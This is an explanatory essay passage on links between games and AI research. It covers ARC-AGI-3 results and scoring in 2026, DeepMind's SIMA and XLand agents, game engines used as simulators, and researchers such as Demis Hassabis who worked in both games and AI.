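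For each level, h is roughly the median number of actions taken, counting only people who completed it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the score depend too much on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice put the best possible result out of reach.

### The results of 2026

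When the benchmark was released in March, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI complained about how the foundation had tested it. According to The Decoder, the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material when it ran out of room. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

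The foundation has since reported results for two setups. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the provider's setup, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the model that came close to a perfect result in September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores of later models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists their highest ones. The best results are:

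| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup gives every model the same help, which makes it better for comparing companies, but the provider's setup is better for comparing machines with people, since human testers also remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. In the provider's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

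People are still much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. Its best run in the provider's setup cost about $340 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Smaller systems also did well. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a system that scored 72.56 per cent without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, running an openly available language model on one graphics card for nine hours. The entry tried a few actions at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It didn't train on the test games, so whatever it learned about a game was in those files.

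Researchers disagree about why earlier models did so badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) says in its subtitle that "perception, not planning" governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's report argues that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game when it used extra software from a team at Duke University. This evidence isn't decisive, because the software let the model examine the grid with code, which may have helped it perceive the game as well as remember it. Opus 4.6 still scored zero on another game with the same software, which supports Chollet's warning that people can make a system better at some tasks without making it more general.

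That warning applies only partly to the results of late 2026. The test games were secret and differed from the published ones, so no developer could write in their solutions, and the models learned each game from very little play. This is strong evidence that training on a huge variety of material can produce an ability to learn new things, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions within the game, whereas Chollet's formula also divides by everything a system knew and experienced beforehand. Nobody has a good way to compare a language model's reading, which far exceeds any person's, with a person's childhood and evolutionary history.

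Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzle games. The foundation suspects this happened with its older tests, because Google's Gemini 3 matched ARC's numbers to the right colours without being told which was which. Such training would make the achievement less general, though it would not explain how a model works out the rules of a game it has never seen.

ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but doesn't call GPT-6 Astra an AGI. It says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that anyone had built one. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of life. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

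### Agents that play many games

While ARC-AGI-3 uses tiny abstract games, Google DeepMind's SIMA project aims for generality in large commercial games, such as the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky* and the comedy *Goat Simulator 3*. The first SIMA, announced in March 2024, took the screen image and an instruction in ordinary English, such as to climb a ladder, as input and acted through a keyboard and mouse. Unlike a Sim or a warehouse guard, it had no access to the game's data, so it had to recognise a door from its appearance.

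One experiment left a game out of the training. On average, a program trained on the other games did nearly as well in the missing game as one trained only on that game. This is what we would expect if practice in one game carries over to another. But many of these games share controls and ideas, so a program that has learned to open a menu in one has less to learn in the next.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, adds the company's Gemini language model. It can discuss what the player wants, break a goal into steps and explain what it is doing. It roughly doubled the first version's success rate and could carry out instructions in games it hadn't trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. It still had trouble with long tasks, precise mouse and keyboard control, and remembering earlier events.

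SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing and could then continue learning without them. In a new game, Gemini proposed tasks and judged the attempts, and the next version of the agent trained on the results. Errors in Gemini's judgments can teach the agent the wrong behavior. For example, if Gemini scores standing beside a tree as chopping it down, the agent may learn to stand beside trees. Human recordings avoid this problem, but they are expensive and exist only for games that people have already played.

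Researchers can also generate the games. For its XLand project in 2021, DeepMind used a program to produce around 700,000 simple games in 4,000 three-dimensional worlds, and adjusted the selection so that the games were neither too easy nor too hard for its agents. The agents later coped with games they hadn't trained on, such as a form of hide-and-seek, often by experimenting until something worked. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a world from a written description, one frame at a time, as the player moves through it. When Google DeepMind put its SIMA 2 agent into such worlds, the agent could find its way around and follow instructions.

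A generated world provides endless variety, but it stays consistent for only a few minutes and has no written rules. A program can check whether an agent has opened a chest in a normal game, but in a generated world the result has to be inferred from the images, with the same risk of error as before.

SIMA 2 and ARC-AGI-3 involve different parts of generality, so success at one would not guarantee success at the other. SIMA 2 has to interpret rich images and everyday language, but a person normally tells it what to do. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal, though in a very plain world.

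### Game engines as training worlds

A game engine is the reusable software that draws a game's picture, simulates movement and keeps track of objects. Engines have probably helped AI research more than any method for controlling game characters has. DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and other tasks for learning programs, runs on the engine of *Quake III Arena*. CARLA, a widely used simulator for driverless cars, runs on Unreal Engine, and XLand was built with Unity. Using these engines let researchers build on years of graphics and physics work that game companies had paid for.

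A simulated car can crash a thousand times without hurting anyone, and many copies can drive at once. The engine also has a record of what every object is, which helps in training programs that recognise images. In 2016 Stephan Richter and colleagues collected about 25,000 street scenes from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* and labelled every part of each picture with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. By following the game's instructions to the graphics card, they cut the work to about seven seconds a picture, or some 49 hours in all. Labelling a real photograph in the same detail took an hour or more, so 25,000 would have taken one person over twelve years of full-time work. A program trained on the game pictures and a third of a standard set of real ones did better than one trained on the whole real set.

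The labels on doors and furniture that let developers avoid the problem of perception thus helped other programs to solve it.

A program trained in a simulation may fail in reality because of differences between the two, which roboticists call the reality gap. A game engine's physics only has to look right to players, so a box that slides slightly too far does no harm in a game, but a robot hand that has learned to rely on the wrong friction will drop things. The usual remedy is to randomly vary the simulation, including the weights of objects, friction, colours and lighting, so that the program can handle the real world as one more variation.

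OpenAI used this method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The program practised for the equivalent of about a hundred years in simulation, and the skill then worked on a real hand. OpenAI used Unity to render the images that trained the program to see the block, but simulated the physics with MuJoCo, which was written for research. Some robot simulators do use physics software from games. Nvidia bought PhysX in 2008, promoted it as a way to make explosions and cloth in games more realistic, and later made it part of its simulators for training robots.

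The ARC Prize Foundation started building ARC-AGI-3 in Unity, a commercial game engine, but found the engine too heavy and slow. It then wrote its own simple engine that could run at least 1,000 frames a second.

### People who moved between games and research

Demis Hassabis is the best-known person to have worked in both game development and AI research. As a teenager, he joined Peter Molyneux's company Bullfrog and helped design and program *Theme Park* (1994), in which the player builds an amusement park for simulated visitors. He later worked on the AI of *Black & White*, then founded Elixir Studios. After Elixir closed in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

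AlphaGo's main methods (neural networks, reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo search) came from universities and research laboratories, and the evidence does not show that it grew out of the creature in *Black & White*. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had co-founded Elixir with Hassabis. He then went to the University of Alberta, a centre of research on reinforcement learning, and wrote his doctoral thesis on applying it to Go. Hassabis and Silver brought experience of running large software projects and a conviction that games were good places to develop AI. By Hassabis's account, a game also influenced his choice of problem, because *Foldit*, an online game in which players fold proteins, helped to convince him that a program could learn to fold them.

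Richard Evans led the AI programming on *Black & White*, worked on *The Sims 3* and later joined DeepMind. In 2018 he and Edward Grefenstette published a system that learns logical rules from a small number of examples, some of them wrong. The system builds openly on an academic field called inductive logic programming. It doesn't reuse the methods of the *Black & White* creature, which worked out which towns to attack from nine attempts, though Evans's interest in learning readable rules may well have lasted.

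Others moved from games into research, or from universities into related fields. After *F.E.A.R.*, Jeff Orkin went to the MIT Media Lab, where he recorded thousands of people playing a waitress and a customer in an online restaurant so that a program could learn behaviour and conversation from them instead of from a programmer's rules. According to Riverview AI, Michael van Lent, Laird's co-author, later designed military training software, including *Full Spectrum Warrior*. He was returning to simulations, which he and Laird had earlier left to work on games. When they wrote their paper, they already knew of at least five people with AI doctorates working in the games industry.

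### Documented influence and later resemblance

To show that someone carried an idea between game development and academic AI, one needs a paper that credits the idea, software that contains it, or at least the person's own account. A career in both fields shows only that the person could have carried it. Behaviour trees meet this standard, since robotics researchers name the game programmers they learned from. The engines, the graphics cards and the pictures from *Grand Theft Auto V* meet it too.

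ARC-AGI-3 passes it too, and is the clearest case of game developers' working habits helping research on intelligence. The foundation set up its own game studio and hired developers to invent the games. They proposed an idea, built a prototype, and tried it on colleagues and then on strangers, often with three or four games under way at once. Testers came in three days a week. The team watched recordings to see where people got stuck, then revised the level. Bungie had improved *Halo* in much the same way. Designing levels that teach through play, without written instructions, is a game designer's skill. Without it, the foundation couldn't have told whether people failed because a game was hard or because it was confusing.

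Other parallels are only resemblances. AI companies now let language models use outside tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, by giving the model a short description of what each tool does and how to call it. The model compares the descriptions and picks a tool, much as a Sim compares the advertisements of a fridge and a shower. Will Wright's design used the same idea earlier, but programmers had been writing self-describing software components for years before *The Sims*, so the designers of these tools didn't need to learn it from a game.

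XLand trained its agents on games of suitable difficulty, and AlphaStar's league matched programs with opponents that were hard for them to beat. Level designers also adjust difficulty, to keep players from getting bored or giving up. Teachers and animal trainers start with easy tasks too, so the idea is not unique to games. Machine-learning researchers usually call training ordered this way a curriculum, a word they took from schools.
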